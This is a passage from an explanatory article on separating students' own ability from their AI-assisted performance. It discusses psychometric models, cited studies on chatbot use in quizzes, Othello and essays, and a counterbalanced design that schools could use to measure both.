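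The correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with AI was 0.34, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.54. Among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, it was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79). The higher figure deserves more weight because six questions measure ability alone better than three. Either way, people who did well alone tended to do well with AI, but their ranking with AI differed considerably from their ranking alone. Some of the difference seems to come from how people used the chatbot. Those whose prompts took account of what information it did and didn't have performed better with it but not detectably better alone.

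Riedl and Weidmann also report that AI narrowed the skill gap by about 59%, which is the fall in the variance of ability, from 1.39 to 0.58. The standard deviation fell by about 35%, so the distance between a typical strong person and a typical weak one shrank by roughly a third. Some of that narrowing occurred because strong people were already close to getting everything right.

The model doesn't reliably measure an individual student's ability. Each person answered only three questions alone, so the typical uncertainty in the estimate of a person's ability (0.91) was larger than the standard deviation of ability across people (0.85). Riedl and Weidmann therefore make claims only about the group as a whole.

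### From right answers to marked essays

An essay gets a mark on a scale, and the mark depends on who gives it. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe an established model for such scores. They are developing their own test of work with AI, so they have an interest in showing that such tests can work. The model, called many-facet Rasch, is

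ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

where Pₖ is the probability that a marker gives the essay k marks, Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of one mark fewer, and ln is the natural logarithm. Theta is again the student's ability, δ (delta) is the difficulty of the task, λ (lambda) is how severe the marker is, and τₖ (tau) is how hard it is to get from k − 1 marks to k.

Suppose a student's ability is 1, the task's difficulty is 0.2 and the step from 3 marks to 4 is 0.1. If a severe marker (λ = 0.5) is choosing between 3 and 4, the student has a 55% chance of getting the 4. With a lenient marker (λ = −0.5), she has a 77% chance. If severe markers marked most of the unaided essays, a researcher who ignored severity would overestimate inflation.

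To measure both abilities, researchers could combine the two models, using θ for essays written alone and κ for essays written with AI. They would also need to allow for markers who are harsher on prose that looks artificial. The marks for content, language and organisation wouldn't be independent evidence, because all three come from one essay on one topic. Peh and colleagues advise treating several questions about the same case as a single unit, and that advice would apply here too.

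Essays also depend heavily on the topic. Research on practical tests has repeatedly found that doing well on one task predicts success on another only weakly, which makes the reliability of 0.8 assumed above generous for a single essay. Generalisability theory, a method for separating sources of error, shows what more essays and more markers would each add:

reliability = S ÷ (S + T/n + M/m + E/(n × m))

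Here S is the variance due to students' ability, T is the variance from students doing better on some topics than others, M is the variance from markers favouring different students, and E is the remaining variance. The student writes n essays, and m markers read each one. The next table uses invented values of 9, 4, 0.5 and 2 for S, T, M and E.

| Essays per student | Markers per essay | Reliability |
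|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.82 |

With these values, adding two essays improves the measurement far more than adding a second marker. Assisted essays have another source of error, because a chatbot may answer the same prompt well one day and less well the next.

A more serious difficulty is the "AI floor", Peh and colleagues' term for the success rate of someone who just submits the AI's answer. They show that the floor multiplies the information a task gives about a person by 1 − c/P, where c is the floor and P is that person's overall chance of success. If the AI's answer passes 80% of the time and a candidate passes 90% of the time, the task gives only 11% of the information it would without the floor. Examiners would need about nine such tasks to learn as much as they would from one task without the floor.

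Researchers could estimate the floor for an essay task by having the chatbot write on each topic several times and mixing its essays in with the students'. Peh and colleagues add that researchers should try the best low-effort prompt, not just the plainest one, and repeat the check whenever the chatbot changes. If the chatbot's unedited essays average 13 out of 15, the assisted task leaves little room to measure students' skill.

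### When people who do well with help do badly alone

The two abilities were positively related in Riedl and Weidmann's data, but not in a game experiment reported in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used Othello, a board game in which the player with more discs at the end wins. One group of 111 adults played the end of a game with a chat assistant and then two similar endings without it. Another 100 people played all three without AI.

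In the first round, people with the assistant finished with an average of 27.3 discs out of 64, compared with 21.5 for those without AI. The groups did about equally well on the two later puzzles. Among the 97 people who had the assistant available in the first round and completed every round, assisted and unassisted results correlated at −0.307. Li and colleagues also grouped the players by whether they did well or badly in each part.

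| Result with the assistant | Number of people | Did well alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Did well | 29 | 11 (38%) |
| Did badly | 68 | 45 (66%) |

How people used the assistant helps to explain this. Those who asked for the next move more often tended to do better in the assisted round (a correlation of 0.375) and worse alone (−0.222). One player began with "where?!", then sent "now?" four times and narrowly won the assisted round, but later averaged 24 discs alone. Another player, who asked about general strategy and never asked for a move, lost the assisted round with 19 discs but then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the highest result in the study.

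This doesn't prove that asking for answers made people worse players. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and the few measures of skill taken beforehand barely predicted later results. Li and colleagues also excluded people who considered themselves skilled at Othello, which reduced the variation in ability that could have produced a positive correlation. They gave the assistant the best move each time, so anyone who kept asking could play almost perfectly.

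A writing class would share some features of both studies. Pupils' English varies widely, so strong writers should do better with or without help, but a chatbot can also write the whole essay for anyone who asks. The correlation between assisted and unaided scores could therefore be clearly positive if everyone takes similar help, and close to zero or negative if the weakest writers take the most.

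### Why an assisted mark can't simply be corrected

To correct a homework mark for the effect of AI without setting a supervised essay, a teacher would need to account for how much help each student took. Subtracting the average amount by which AI raised the class's marks would leave every student in the same order, because it would take as many marks from a student who wrote alone as from one who pasted in the whole essay.

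Even that isn't enough when the help was substantial. Rearranging the mixture model used earlier, in which w is the LLM's share of the text, gives

own ability = (assisted mark − w × the LLM's level) ÷ (1 − w)

The division also magnifies any error in the assisted mark. The results below are for a student who gets 10 when the LLM's level is 11 and the mark has an error SD of 1.5.

| LLM's share (w) | Student's own ability | Error SD of that estimate |
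|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 15 |

The same homework mark could come from a strong writer or a very weak one. When AI's share of an essay is 0.8 or more, an estimate of the student's own ability is useless on a 15-mark scale, even if the teacher knows the share exactly, because so little of the essay is the student's own work. Records such as highlighted sentences and chat logs give only a rough idea of that share.

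Comparing two essays can recover a student's own ability only if at least one was written without AI. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) reports on a computing course in which each student wrote two essays and the researchers recorded AI use. In analyses of 333 students in 2025 and 343 in 2026, AI use had no significant effect on the second essay's score once the researchers adjusted for the first. They describe the first score as a measure of writing ability, but some students may have had AI help with that essay too. A student who would earn 6 alone but gets 10 with AI both times has the same scores as one who earns 10 alone both times. Adjusting for an assisted score can therefore remove the inflation the researchers are looking for.

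### A design that could measure both

A school that wants to know how well its pupils write both alone and with a particular chatbot needs two topics of the same kind. It should divide the pupils at random into four groups.

| Group | First session | A week or more later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Topic A, alone | Topic B, with the chatbot |
| 2 | Topic B, alone | Topic A, with the chatbot |
| 3 | Topic A, with the chatbot | Topic B, alone |
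| 4 | Topic B, with the chatbot | Topic A, alone |

This is called counterbalancing. If topic B is 1.5 marks harder, groups 1 and 4 will seem to gain 1.5 marks too little from AI and groups 2 and 3 will seem to gain 1.5 too much, so the errors cancel in the average. Each pupil's measured gain is still off by 1.5 marks, but the school can use all the pupils' marks to estimate how much harder topic B was and adjust for it.

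Varying the order of assisted and unaided work also matters, because the first task can affect performance on the second. In the Korean study *When Scaffolding Breaks*, pupils always wrote with AI first and then alone on the same topic, so their unaided essays could draw on what they remembered. Riedl and Weidmann's participants always worked alone first, which could have improved their later answers through practice, although a separate check suggested that practice didn't explain the gains.

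Both sessions should take place in a supervised room with the same keyboards and time limit. The school would provide the chatbot and save every prompt and reply, to see whether pupils with large gaps had the chatbot write for them or used it for ideas and corrections. A good text detector could roughly check the unaided essays. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a detector found signs of AI text in the essays students wrote with access to AI, but not in those they wrote alone a week later. But it also flagged 6.6% of the text by students without access in the first session, so it couldn't settle a dispute about one pupil.

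Markers should receive all the essays in random order, without names or any indication of which ones involved AI. Each marker should read a similar number of assisted and unaided essays, along with a few that the chatbot wrote by itself. Markers will sometimes recognise the chatbot's style, so it's worth asking them which essays they thought were assisted, but only after they finish marking, because asking earlier could influence the scores.

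One essay of each kind per pupil is enough to estimate the average inflation in a large year group, but the school needs several of each, on different topics, to say anything useful about one pupil. With three of each, and the error SD of 1.5 used above, the uncertainty in a pupil's gap falls from about 4 marks either way to 2.4, and the gap's reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But a class of 30 would write 180 essays, and having two markers read each one, at five minutes per reading, would take 30 hours in total. Most schools could do this only for a sample of pupils, and a teacher deciding who needs more work on tenses would do better to use the time for unaided essays.

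The assisted marks would show how pupils write with one chatbot in a supervised room, which may differ from how they write at home, where they can take as much help as they like. To estimate how much help inflates marks for real homework, the school would have to compare ordinary homework with the unaided essays and accept a less exact record of the help pupils had. It would also have to repeat the assisted part when a new chatbot came out, but the unaided essays would still show what pupils could do when they wrote them.
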